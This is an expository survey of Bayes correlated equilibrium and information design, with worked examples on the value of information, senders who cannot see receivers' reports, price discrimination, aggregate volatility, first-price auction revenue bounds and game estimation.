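Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game from Bassan and co-authors. A card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour, and the second hears it before naming one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player always contradicts the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

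If only the second player has seen the card, she names the true colour and the first player matches it by luck half the time, so she expects $4 and he expects $1. If he then sees the card too, his payoff rises to $2 and hers falls to $2. Each player gains from seeing the card, given what the other knows, but they both end up with less than when neither had seen it. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) cites a related result by Abraham Neyman, who showed in 1991 that information cannot hurt a player if the others are unaware that she has it.

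Bergemann and Morris separate two effects of giving players more information. Players can match their actions to circumstances more closely, so more outcomes become feasible. Each player also has more opportunities to profit by departing from a plan, so fewer outcomes are compatible with everyone's incentives. In the card game, the pair earns $6 in total by always disagreeing and $4 by agreeing, but a second player who has seen the card will not name the wrong colour in order to disagree.

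Each effect can occur alone. In a common-interest game, where all players have the same payoff, nobody wants to depart from the best joint plan, so only feasibility matters and information is valuable. Under BCE, the feasibility effect disappears because the sender can supply any information the players lack. Only the incentive effect remains, so more initial information can only shrink the set of possible outcomes.

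Redundant signals complicate the common-interest case. Suppose two players both get 1 if they choose the same action in the good state or different actions in the bad state, and 0 otherwise. With no information, they expect ½ whatever they do. If they hold the two halves from Liang's example, they get 1 every time by each choosing according to his own half, although neither learns anything about the state. So individual sufficiency ranks information structures correctly in common-interest games only if players can also use devices that correlate their actions without changing anyone's beliefs. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, build such devices into the definition of equilibrium by using belief-invariant decision rules, in which the probability of each recommendation to a player depends only on that player's own type. The combination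 of recommendations can still depend on the state, as the combination of the two halves does.

In general games, both effects operate at once, and the balance depends on the payoffs. This is why Blackwell's order has no simple many-player counterpart based on value. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) adds that the value of information may not be well defined, since a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs before and after the change in information. Even when the equilibrium is unique in both cases, a player can prefer less information.

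Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. There a player can ignore new information and still guarantee himself what he could before, however his opponent reacts. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Marcin Pęski that characterises exactly when one information structure is better than another for a given player in all such games. One structure is better for him if it can be reached from the other by improving his information, garbling his opponent's, or both.

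*Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) ranks information structures by how well they serve a sequence of people who each learn from the choices of those before them. Any structure that ranks higher this way also ranks higher in Blackwell's order, but the converse fails, so a report that would help every person acting alone can be worse for the sequence as a whole.

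## What can a sender achieve who cannot see the receivers' information?

The omniscient sender fits each recommendation to what the receiver already knows. In practice a sender may not have this information, since a firm, for example, need not show the government its consultant's report. Bergemann and Morris therefore define two weaker senders, who can make their messages depend on the state but cannot see the receivers' types. One asks each receiver for his type before making a recommendation. The other cannot ask, so she sends each receiver a list with one recommendation for every type he might have.

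### A sender who asks

A receiver who has to report his type can lie, disobey the recommendation, or do both. We can describe any such plan by a false type t_i′ and a function δ_i that gives the action he will take after each recommendation. A decision rule σ is incentive compatible if no plan of this kind pays. For every receiver i, every true type t_i, every t_i′ and every δ_i,

Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|t, θ) u_i(a, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|(t_i′, t_−i), θ) u_i((δ_i(a_i), a_−i), θ).

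Both sums run over the state, the others' types and the whole action profile a, including receiver i's own recommendation, because he has to decide whether to lie before he hears it. The condition reduces to ordinary obedience if t_i′ = t_i, and to truth-telling if δ_i leaves every recommendation unchanged. The remaining cases are double deviations, in which the receiver lies and then disobeys. Bergemann and Morris show that a sender who asks receivers for their types can bring about a decision rule exactly when it is incentive compatible.

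### A sender who cannot ask

A list for receiver i is a function b_i from his types to his actions. The sender draws a combination b of lists, one for each receiver, with probability φ(b|θ), and each receiver privately reads his own. Together the lists produce the decision rule

σ(a|t, θ) = Σ φ(b|θ), summed over all b with b(t) = a.

Obedience now has to hold for a receiver who has read his entire list. For every t_i, every b_i and every alternative a_i′,

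Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) φ(b|θ) [u_i(b(t), θ) − u_i((a_i′, b_−i(t_−i)), θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over θ, t_−i and b_−i. A sender who cannot ask can bring about exactly the rules that some obedient φ produces.

A sender who can neither see the receivers' types nor ask about them faces two limits that a sender who can ask does not. One receiver's action cannot depend on another receiver's type, because the sender never learns it. Each receiver also sees what she would have recommended if his type were different, and this may be evidence about the state. With a single receiver, only the second limit matters.

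### One firm with a hidden report

Bergemann and Morris work through the one-firm case with x = 0.9 and a private report that is correct with probability q = 0.7. The firm's threshold is then 0.526, so on its own it would invest after a good report but not after a bad one.

An omniscient government always recommends investment in the good state. In the bad state it recommends investment to every firm with a good report and to 38.6 per cent of firms with a bad one. Its payoff is 0.785. This rule fails if the government has to ask firms for their reports, because a firm with a good report does better by claiming a bad one. The government would still tell it to invest whenever the state was good, and would usually tell it not to invest when the state was bad.

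Truth-telling requires

- type g: 0.63 p_Gg − 0.3 p_Bg ≥ 0.63 p_Gb − 0.3 p_Bb
- type b: 0.27 p_Gb − 0.7 p_Bb ≥ 0.27 p_Gg − 0.7 p_Bg.

Two constraints are enough to find the government's best payoff. Twice the government's payoff is 0.7 p_Gg + 0.3 p_Gb + 0.3 p_Bg + 0.7 p_Bb. Type g's truth-telling condition limits 0.3 p_Bg to 0.63(p_Gg − p_Gb) + 0.3 p_Bb, so the total is at most 1.33 p_Gg − 0.33 p_Gb + p_Bb. Type b's obedience condition limits p_Bb to 0.386 p_Gb, so the total is at most 1.33 p_Gg + 0.056 p_Gb. Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, this is at most 1.386, and the government's best payoff is half of that, 0.693.

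The government reaches 0.693 with recommendations that don't depend on the firm's report, so it need not ask for one. It recommends investment whenever the state is good and 38.6 per cent of the time when the state is bad.

The loss of 0.092 comes entirely from firms with good reports, which now learn the truth in 61.4 per cent of bad cases instead of investing in all of them. The firm's payoff rises by the same 0.092, from 0.165 to 0.257. A rival who wants to prevent investment also does worse without seeing the firm's report. She can reduce investment only to 26.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent if she sees it.

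The firm can gain by hiding its report from the government even when the report is too weak to act on. With x = 0.55 and a report that is right 60 per cent of the time, the same two constraints limit the probability of investment to 0.683 if the government cannot see the report, compared with 0.775 if it can. The firm earns 0.092 instead of zero.

### Why asking adds nothing with two states and two actions

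Adding multiples of the two truth-telling conditions shows that p_Gg ≥ p_Gb and p_Bg ≥ p_Bb. In each state, the firm must hear "invest" at least as often after claiming a good report as after claiming a bad one. The government can therefore replace the question with a list. It draws a secret number between 0 and 1, evenly spread, and each type's entry reads "invest" if the number is below that type's probability for the actual state. Only three lists can result:

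- "invest whatever your report", with probability p_θb in state θ
- "invest only if your report is good", with probability p_θg − p_θb
- "stay out whatever your report", with probability 1 − p_θg.

A firm with a bad report is willing to follow the first list because it was willing to follow the original recommendation to invest, and a firm with a good report is more optimistic still. The same argument in reverse covers the third list. After the middle list, a firm with a good report should invest if

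0.63(p_Gg − p_Gb) − 0.3(p_Bg − p_Bb) ≥ 0,

which is type g's truth-telling condition with the terms rearranged. A firm with a bad report should stay out if the corresponding sum with its own weights is at most zero, and that is type b's truth-telling condition. A lie changes the firm's action only in the cases covered by the middle list, so a firm that would not lie is also willing to follow that list.

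Double deviations add no constraint here either. A firm that plans to take the same action whatever the recommendation gains nothing from lying, and ordinary obedience already makes that plan unprofitable. The only other way to disobey is to do the opposite of every recommendation, which doesn't benefit the firm either.

Kolotilin and co-authors proved in 2017 that asking the receiver for their information also makes no difference to what the sender can achieve in a model where the two know about different things. They call persuasion private when the sender asks and public when the sender does not.

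### How a small investment breaks the tie

Suppose the firm can also make the small investment, which still pays −0.5 in the bad state but now pays 0.6 in the good one. Like Bergemann and Morris, we consider only rules that never recommend it. The government's best payoffs are:

| sender | two actions | small investment available |
|---|---|---|
| omniscient | 0.785 | 0.740 |
| asks for the report | 0.693 | 0.639 |
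| cannot ask | 0.693 | 0.629 |

A government that asks the firm about its report now does best by recommending investment at different rates for the two answers. If the firm claims a good report, the government always recommends "invest" in the good state and does so 79.6 per cent of the time in the bad state. If the firm claims a bad report, the rates are 70.8 per cent in the good state and 18.2 per cent in the bad state. A firm with a good report that hears "invest" assigns probability 0.746 to the good state. It prefers the full investment to the small one at any probability above 0.625, so it obeys.

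If the government could not ask firms about their reports, it would have to send them the lists. A firm with a good report would then sometimes read "invest only if your report is good". That list is more common in the bad state, so the firm's probability of the good state would be only 0.526, and it would make the small investment. When the government can ask, it tells the firm only "invest", and the firm cannot tell this case from the more encouraging one. A government that cannot ask therefore goes back to giving every firm the same recommendation, which yields 0.629.

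Double deviations also matter once there are three actions. Consider a rule that always tells a firm with a good report to invest, and tells a firm with a bad report to invest 59.7 per cent of the time in the good state and 15.3 per cent in the bad one. It would give the government 0.643, and it satisfies obedience and truth-telling separately. A firm with a good report earns 0.33 whether it reports honestly or claims a bad report and obeys. But it earns 0.372 if it claims a bad report, invests fully when told to, and makes the small investment when told to stay out, so the rule fails.

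The equivalence can also fail with two actions if there are more states or more receivers. Bergemann and Morris split the bad state into two equally likely versions, B1 and B2, and give the firm a meaningless label, 1 or 2. A firm labelled 1 receives the recommendation "invest" in the good state and in B1, and a firm labelled 2 receives it in the good state and in B2. After "invest", the good state is twice as likely as the bad one, so the firm complies if x is above ½. If the firm sees the list of recommendations for both labels, it learns the state and invests only in the good state.

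In their two-firm example, the firms do not affect each other's payoffs, and the first has a more accurate report than the second. The government asks the first firm whether its report is good and, if so, tells both to invest. For x close to 1, both firms comply. If the government cannot ask, it cannot make the second firm's action depend on the first firm's report.

### Correlated equilibrium with a single state

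When there is only one state and nobody has private information, the three senders can achieve the same outcomes, because there is no private information to see or ask about. BCE is then Aumann's correlated equilibrium, and the sender can only coordinate the players' actions.

Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers choose between giving way and driving on. Each gets 6 if both give way and 0 if both drive on. If only one gives way, he gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one driver gives way, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or drive on, so he gets 4 on average by complying and 3.5 by driving on. A driver told to drive on knows that the other is giving way, so he gets 7 by complying and 6 by giving way.

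Each driver's expected payoff is 5. The game has three Nash equilibria, with payoffs (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔). No lottery over these can give both drivers 5, because the two drivers' payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in each equilibrium.

### Forges's five definitions

When players have private information, correlated equilibrium has several definitions, because the order in which a mediator learns and reveals that information matters. The older literature assumed that the mediator knows at most what the players know between them, so σ(a|t, θ) does not vary with θ once the types t are fixed. Bergemann and Morris call this join feasibility. Such a mediator can tell a lone firm nothing new. If x = 0.9 and the firm's report is correct 70 per cent of the time, the firm invests when the report is good, and the probability of investment is 0.5. BCE drops join feasibility, so the omniscient government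 can raise that probability to 0.785.

Bergemann and Morris restate Forges's five definitions as combinations of join feasibility with the conditions above:

| concept | condition beyond join feasibility | matching sender |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian solution | obedience | omniscient |
| belief-invariant Bayesian solution | obedience, and a player's recommendation tells him nothing new about the others' types | none |
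| agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | the mediator draws lists without seeing the types, and each player obeys after seeing only the entry for his own type | none |
| communication equilibrium | incentive compatibility | asks |
| strategic-form correlated equilibrium | the mediator draws lists, and each player obeys after reading his whole list | cannot ask |

Bergemann and Morris had already matched the three senders to three of these concepts in 2016. Each match holds when the sender knows nothing beyond the types.

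Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium is also an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium. Every agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium is a belief-invariant Bayesian solution, and all five concepts lie inside the Bayesian solution. Forges gave examples showing that no other inclusion holds in general, so neither the set of communication equilibria nor the set of agent-normal-form correlated equilibria always contains the other.

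For a single receiver's incentives, the concepts differ in how much of the list he can see. In the agent normal form, he sees only the entry for his true type. In a communication equilibrium, he chooses which one entry to see by choosing which type to report. In the strategic form, he sees every entry. An example in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) separates the strategic form from the other two.

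Player 2 receives a number from 1 to 4, and player 1 has three possible types. The first type can take a safe payoff of ½ or guess the number and get 1 if he is right. Player 1's recommendations form a list with one entry for each type. The second type's entry reveals whether the number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the third type's entry reveals whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. If the first type lies about his type, he sees one of these entries and guesses correctly half the time, so he gains nothing over the safe payoff. If he saw the whole list, he could work out the number and get 1 every time. The rule is therefore a communication equilibrium and an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium, but not a strategic-form correlated equilibrium.

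Fujii notes that the agent normal form is hard to connect to a real situation. A mediator who gives each player only the recommendation for his true type must know that type, and she could then use it to choose better recommendations.

Forges also discussed a sixth concept, the universal Bayesian solution, in which the mediator knows all the types and the players initially know none, not even their own. The types then serve as an unknown state. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2009) gives a finer classification, sorting mechanisms by how their messages relate to the players' types, whether the messages are independent, and whether they involve chance. It finds 14 or 15 classes of correlated equilibrium outcomes and 15 to 17 of communication equilibrium outcomes. Without private information, there are only three classes.

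### Recommendations that leave beliefs unchanged

A belief-invariant rule can coordinate players but cannot inform them, because the probability of each recommendation to a player depends only on his own type. It could not persuade a lone firm to invest. The printed definition in Bergemann and Morris's survey lets that probability also vary with the state, which would allow a recommendation to reveal the state. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, explicitly rule out this dependence on the state.

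They study an analyst who knows roughly what players believe about the state and about each other's beliefs, but not what correlated signals they may share. In their example, a common-interest game, two uninformed players each get 1 if their actions match in the first of two equally likely states or differ in the second, and 0 otherwise. Every Bayes Nash equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of ½.

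A belief-invariant BCE gives a payoff of 1. The mediator tosses a coin to choose between the two matching pairs of actions in the first state and between the two differing pairs in the second.

Morris and Ui then change the game slightly. They draw a whole number n that equals k with probability ε(1 − ε)^k. If n is 0, a third state occurs, in which player 1 always prefers action α and player 2 wants to do the opposite of player 1. Odd values of n give the first state, and positive even values give the second. Player 1 learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and player 2 learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … does. When ε is small, both players put almost exactly ½ on each of the original states, as before.

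But now the game has a unique equilibrium, which we can find step by step. At {0}, player 1 plays α. At {0, 1}, player 2 thinks n = 0 slightly more likely than n = 1, so she plays the other action, β. At {1, 2}, player 1 thinks the first state slightly more likely and expects β, so he matches it. At {2, 3}, player 2 thinks the second state slightly more likely and expects β, so she plays α. The same reasoning determines the action at every later set. The players match actions in the first state and choose different actions in the second, so they get 1 in both. As ε shrinks, their behaviour approaches the belief-invariant BCE but stays far from every Bayes Nash equilibrium of the original game.

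Morris and Ui call a set of belief-invariant BCE robust if every sufficiently close game has a belief-invariant BCE close to one in the set. Close games may differ slightly in beliefs and occasionally in payoffs, and may have any amount of hidden correlation. Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for robustness based on a potential function, a function v(a, θ) that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes his action. In a game with a potential function, the belief-invariant BCE that maximise the expected value of v form a robust set. The theorem also covers generalised potentials, which are defined over sets of actions.

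The players in the example share the same payoff, so that payoff is a potential. Only the coin-toss rule earns the maximum of 1 without changing beliefs, so it is robust. Hidden correlation is less of a problem in supermodular games, where each player gains more from a higher action when the others choose higher actions. If such a game has a potential and a unique Bayes Nash equilibrium that maximises it, that equilibrium is robust.

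### What "Bayes correlated equilibrium" means in work on learning

Computer scientists who study learning in games often use "Bayes correlated equilibrium" for something narrower than the BCE of information design. Fujii's 2023 paper uses the term as a collective name for strategic-form and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria, communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions. All of these satisfy join feasibility, so the mediator has no information of her own. Other papers do not distinguish between the concepts. For example, Jin and Lu's paper on first-price auctions uses a definition equivalent to the Bayesian solution.

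Fujii asks whether players can reach such equilibria without a mediator, by adjusting their play as they repeat a game. A player's regret after T rounds is the most he could have gained by making one fixed change to his behaviour throughout. The allowed changes determine which equilibria low regret leads to. If players may only swap actions for each type, these are agent-normal-form correlated equilibria. If a player may also behave as though he were another type and then swap actions (the double deviation above), they are communication equilibria. Average play is then a communication equilibrium up to an error of the largest regret divided by T.

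Fujii gives an efficient algorithm whose regret grows only with the square root of T, so the error shrinks to zero. Fujii also proves that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The strategic form is harder because a player must consider swapping whole lists. Fujii's algorithm for it takes time exponential in the number of types, and Fujii leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

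These results do not show how to find the Bayes correlated equilibrium that is best for a sender. The players' actions depend only on their own types, so learning cannot reproduce the effect of a report that tells them something new about the state. The equilibrium the procedure finds also need not be the best one for any particular party.

The price of anarchy is the total welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total possible if someone who knew all the types chose everyone's actions. The 2023 paper shows that many known lower bounds on this ratio for Bayes Nash equilibria also hold for the communication equilibria that its learning procedure reaches. This requires that types are independent and that each player's payoff does not depend on the other players' types.

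The welfare guarantee depends on the solution concept. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) considers games such as volunteers choosing tasks, where each extra participant adds less to total welfare than the last. In a broader class of games with independent types, every communication equilibrium and strategic-form correlated equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum welfare, but some game has a Bayesian solution that achieves at most 0.441 of it.

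The concepts also differ in their best equilibria. In a narrower class of games, where each player's payoff equals what he adds to total welfare, some Bayesian solution always achieves maximum welfare. The best communication equilibrium achieves at most four fifths of that maximum in some game, while the best strategic-form correlated equilibrium always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. A mediator who sees everyone's type can therefore do more good than one who has to ask players for their types, and also more harm. If the types are correlated, the guarantee for the worst equilibrium falls to the order of 1/√n for n players under all of these concepts.

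## What can be predicted when nobody knows the information structure?

The government in the investment example commits in advance to how it will report, but few real senders can do this. A regulator that promised a blunt stress test has reason to soften it once it sees which banks are failing, and a ministry can replace consultants whose findings it dislikes. Bergemann and Morris accept that commitment is often implausible, but reply that the framework also works without a sender, which is how they have mostly used it in their own applications.

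An analyst rarely knows what people know, but by the recommendation theorem, anything true of every BCE is true whatever they know. To find the largest value a quantity can take, the analyst solves the problem of an imaginary sender who wants to maximise it. Bergemann and Morris call this metaphorical information design, in contrast to literal design, where someone really chooses the information. In an older example from mechanism design, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) worked out the best trading rules for a buyer and a seller who bargain in private. Nobody can impose such rules, but no way of bargaining can do better.

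An analyst who knows the firm's payoffs and the prior, but not what information the firm has, can still predict that it will invest at most 77.5 per cent of the time, and at least 1.82 times as often in the good state as in the bad one. If she observes investment in 60 per cent of good cases and 40 per cent of bad ones, the ratio is only 1.5, and she can conclude that something other than the firm's information is wrong with her model. These predictions hold without anyone committing to an information structure, but the firm must still interpret its information by Bayes' rule.

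### How much can a monopolist's data change?

A monopolist practises third-degree price discrimination when it divides its customers into groups and charges each group its own price. Pigou argued in 1920 that with two groups and linear demand, output stays the same and total welfare falls. Later economists found conditions on demand under which welfare rises instead. All of them took the groups as given. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) ask in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* what can happen across all possible divisions of the customers.

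In this problem, the monopolist is the receiver, the price is its action, and the state is a customer's valuation, the most the customer would pay. The customer's group is a signal to the monopolist about that valuation. A plan of groups and prices is obedient if each group's price maximizes the monopolist's profit from that group.

Suppose that valuations of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and production costs nothing. With a single price, the monopolist earns 1 per customer by charging 1, 4/3 by charging 2 and 1 by charging 3, so it charges 2. Customers who value the good at 3 gain 1 each, which makes the average consumer surplus 1/3. Serving everyone would create a value of 2 per customer, but the single price creates only 5/3 because customers who value the good at 1 do not buy.

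Three limits apply to any division:

- Consumer surplus is at least 0, because nobody pays more than his valuation.
- Profit is at least 4/3, because the monopolist can ignore the groups and charge everyone 2.
- The two add up to at most 2.

On a graph these limits enclose a triangle, with corners where consumer surplus and profit are (0, 4/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (0, 2). Bergemann and colleagues prove that for every point in the triangle, some division of the customers produces it, and that the same is true for other distributions of valuations. The monopolist earns a profit of 2 when it knows each customer's valuation and charges exactly that.

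A single division reaches both of the other corners:

| group | share of customers | valuation 1 | valuation 2 | valuation 3 | most profitable prices | profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 |
| second | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| third | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Bergemann and Morris include this division in their survey but give the valuation of all customers in the last group as 1 instead of 2. Average profit is 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 = 4/3, the same as with a single price. The monopolist is indifferent between several prices in the first two groups, and consumer surplus depends on which it picks. It is 2/3 if the monopolist always picks the lowest of its best prices, 1/3 if it charges 2 everywhere, and 0 if it always picks the highest.

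Such a division always exists. The populations for which 2 is a best price form a convex set, and at each corner of this set the monopolist earns the same by charging any valuation present. The four corners here are the three groups in the table and a group split evenly between valuations 1 and 2. The actual population lies in the set, so it is a weighted average of corners, and the weights are the group sizes.

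Customers can also get 2/3 from a simpler division that does not need the monopolist to pick the lowest price in a three-way tie. The first group contains all the customers with valuation 1 and half of those with each higher valuation. The monopolist earns the same from charging this group 1 or 2, and less from charging 3. The remaining customers, evenly split between valuations 2 and 3, face a price of 2. If the first group contains slightly fewer customers with valuations 2 and 3, the monopolist strictly prefers to charge it 1, and customers lose very little.

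This result can also be read literally, since an internet company with data on its users could give sellers just enough information to bring prices down. But it would need to learn the valuations without asking customers. Under the simpler division, a customer with valuation 3 pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, and he could pay 1 every time by falsely claiming a valuation of 1.

The full triangle is possible only if the market can be divided in any way. The range of outcomes is smaller if the monopolist can only use certain characteristics, such as age or location, each with its own pattern of demand. It is also smaller when customers choose how much to buy, because the monopolist can then offer quantity discounts within each group, but Bergemann and colleagues find that the range is still large.

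### How much can an average vary?

A macroeconomist may want to know how much total output can fluctuate when each producer has only partial information. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015), in *Information and volatility*, study a large population in which agent i faces a shock θ_i = θ + ε_i. The shock θ is common to all agents, and the individual shocks ε_i are independent. All are normally distributed, with variance σ_θ² for θ and σ_ε² for each ε_i. In the simplest case, each agent wants his action to match θ_i, so he chooses his best estimate of it.

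If every agent knows his own θ_i, the individual shocks cancel out across the population, and the average action equals θ. Its variance is then σ_θ². Across all information structures with normally distributed signals that treat the agents alike, the highest possible variance is

(σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + σ_ε²))² / 4.

If σ_θ² = 1 and σ_ε² = 3, the maximum is (1 + 2)²/4 = 2.25, compared with 1 when each agent knows his own shock.

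The signal that produces this maximum contains no random error. Each agent sees only the sum 3θ + ε_i and cannot tell how much of it comes from each part. The signal's covariance with θ + ε_i is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 and its variance is 9 × 1 + 3 = 12, so the agent's best estimate of θ + ε_i is half the signal, 1.5θ + 0.5ε_i. The ε_i terms again cancel out across agents, leaving an average action of 1.5θ, with variance 2.25.

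Every agent overreacts to the common shock by half because he partly mistakes it for his individual shock. He compensates by underreacting to his individual shock. If the signal put less weight on the common shock, the agents' errors would be less similar. With more weight on the common shock, the signal would carry less information about their individual shocks, so they would respond less. If they saw θ alone, the variance would return to 1.

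As the variance of the common shock approaches zero, the maximum approaches σ_ε²/4, or 0.75 in the example, rather than zero. An economy could therefore fluctuate noticeably in response to events that hardly matter to anyone. The paper describes the maximum as linear in the individual variance, but under the formula this is only roughly true. With σ_θ² = 1, individual variances of 0, 3, 8 and 15 give maximums of 1, 2.25, 4 and 6.25.

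The sender is purely metaphorical because nobody in this economy wants to maximise volatility. Solving her problem gives the largest swing that an economist could attribute to confusion between the two shocks without assuming irrational behaviour.

### What can a seller count on in an auction?

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. Revenue depends heavily on what the bidders know about the object and about each other. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) find the lowest distribution of winning bids that any information structure and equilibrium can produce. In a short introduction to that paper, they work through the case of two bidders who place the same value v on the object, where v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

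If both bidders have the same information, they compete until the price equals the expected value, and the seller earns ½ on average. If only one of them knows v, he bids v/2, the other bids at random between 0 and ½, and average revenue falls to 1/3. Bergemann and colleagues construct a case with even lower revenue. Each bidder draws an independent signal s that is below any number z between 0 and 1 with probability √z, and v equals the higher of the two signals. In equilibrium each bids s/3, so the winning bid is v/3 and average revenue is 1/6.

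A bidder in this equilibrium gains nothing by bidding more. If his signal is 1/4, he bids 1/12 and wins half the time. The object is worth exactly 1/4 whenever he wins, so his expected profit is ½ × (1/4 − 1/12) = 1/12. If he bid 1/3, he would always win, and the object is worth 5/12 on average given his signal, so his expected profit would again be 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12. He is indifferent between his own bid and every higher bid up to 1/3.

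No information structure leaves the seller with less than 1/6. To see why, suppose that the winning bid is an increasing function β(v) and that each bidder is equally likely to win at every value. A bidder could decide to bid β(w) whenever he would otherwise have bid less. He would then win every time that v is below w instead of half the time, but would pay β(w). This plan is unprofitable only if

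∫₀^w (v − β(w)) dv ≤ ½ ∫₀^w (v − β(v)) dv, or equivalently β(w) ≥ w/4 + (1/2w) ∫₀^w β(v) dv.

Bids are never negative, so β(w) is at least w/4. Substituting w/4 into the right-hand side raises the lower bound to 5w/16, and repeating the step raises it to 21w/64 and, in the limit, to w/3. The argument also covers other patterns of winning bids, because matching the lowest bids with the lowest values makes the plan as unattractive as possible.

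An economist can also use the range from 1/6 to 1/2 to infer values from observed bids. Suppose she knows that the value is uniform between 0 and an unknown V, and observes an average winning bid of 10 dollars. Revenue is between V/6 and V/2, so V must be between 20 and 60 dollars, whatever the bidders knew.

When the bidders' values differ, information also affects who wins. With two independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, giving the object to the bidder who values it more creates a surplus of 2/3 on average, and giving it to the other creates 1/3. The auction can end with the worst of these results every time. Suppose that each bidder sees only the other's value and bids half of it. The bidder with the lower value then always wins. Any bid b up to ½ wins when the bidder's own value is below 2b, which averages b, so every such bid gives him zero and he has no reason to change.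 (The short introduction has each bidder bid the full value he sees, but the winner would then always lose money.)

If bidders know their own values, such large losses cannot occur. When those values are also independent, the auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum surplus.

### Bidders that learn by trial and error

These bounds assume that bidders draw every possible inference from their information. Many bidders are now algorithms that adjust their bids by simple learning rules, which typically guarantee only that no single fixed bid would have done better over the whole history. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, from October 2026, derives the lowest revenue under this weaker condition, the coarse version of obedience.

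Suppose an object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and two bidders who both know its value bid 0 when it is worth 0 and 1/3 when it is worth 1. Each bidder's expected profit is ½ × ½ × 2/3 = 1/6. A bidder who always bid slightly more than 1/3 would always win, but half the time he would pay about 1/3 for a worthless object, so his expected profit would be just under 1/6. No fixed bid would earn him more than 1/6. But he would gain by bidding slightly more than 1/3 when the object is worth 1 and still bidding 0 when it is worth 0, so this is not a BCE.

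For a common value uniform between 0 and 1, the lowest revenues are:

| number of bidders | bidders who meet full obedience | bidders who meet only the coarse condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.242 |

In the worst coarse case with two bidders, both bid zero whenever the value is below 0.673, so the seller gives the object away about two-thirds of the time. A bidder who always bid a little above zero would win all of these free objects and almost nothing else, earning 0.226 on average. He earns the same by bidding as the other does, because he then wins half of the free objects and half of those sold at a positive price, so he has no reason to switch. With more bidders, each one's share of the total profit is smaller, so the seller cannot do as badly. Both columns approach 0.25, but the gap shrinks only at the rate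 (log N)/N for N bidders.

The first-price auction still has the best guarantee among the standard formats. In a second-price or English auction, where the winner pays what the other bidder offered, the guarantee is zero. A reserve price, below which the seller keeps the object, can raise the guarantee substantially when there are few bidders.

### Estimating a game without fixing what players know

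Economists often use observed choices to estimate the payoffs behind them, and the estimates depend on what they assume the players knew. Suppose a firm invests in 70 per cent of markets and an economist, who knows that x is 0.55, wants to estimate how often conditions are good. If she assumes that the firm always knows the state, her estimate is 70 per cent. If she assumes only that it has some information, its posterior must be between 0.645 and 1 when it invests and between 0 and 0.645 when it stays out. The prior is the average posterior, so it is between 0.7 × 0.645 = 0.45 and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.645 = 0.89.

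The range from 0.45 to 0.89 is the identified set, meaning all parameter values compatible with the data and the assumptions. In larger models, the economist solves a linear programme for each candidate value to check whether some BCE reproduces the observed frequencies of actions.

Grieco's *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, on the entry and exit of grocery stores, was an early attempt to relax assumptions about information. It allows a family of information structures, and finds that more restrictive assumptions can give qualitatively misleading answers about what would happen under other conditions. Magnolfi and Roncoroni's *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* goes further and allows every information structure in which players know their own payoffs. It finds that the identified sets are informative in simple games even when the data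 vary little between markets.

Analysts who use Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) do not have to assume what information the players have or which equilibrium they choose. Players in two markets with the same payoffs and prior may have different information or play different equilibria, but the behaviour in each market is a BCE, and an average of BCE is also a BCE.

*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) tightens the bounds by using the fact that firms can often see and learn from what their rivals have done. The founder of Tully's Coffee, for example, said that his early strategy was to open across the street from every Starbucks, because Starbucks was good at finding locations. If firms could have reacted to each other and have not, each firm's choice must still be optimal given the others' choices.

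Koh calls a decision rule a Bayes stable equilibrium if players would follow their recommendations even when these are public. For every receiver i, every type t_i, every full action profile a and every alternative a_i′,

Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|t, θ) [u_i(a, θ) − u_i((a_i′, a_−i), θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs only over the state and the others' types. Obedience also sums over the others' actions a_−i. Adding up the stability conditions for all a_−i gives the obedience condition, so every Bayes stable equilibrium is a BCE.

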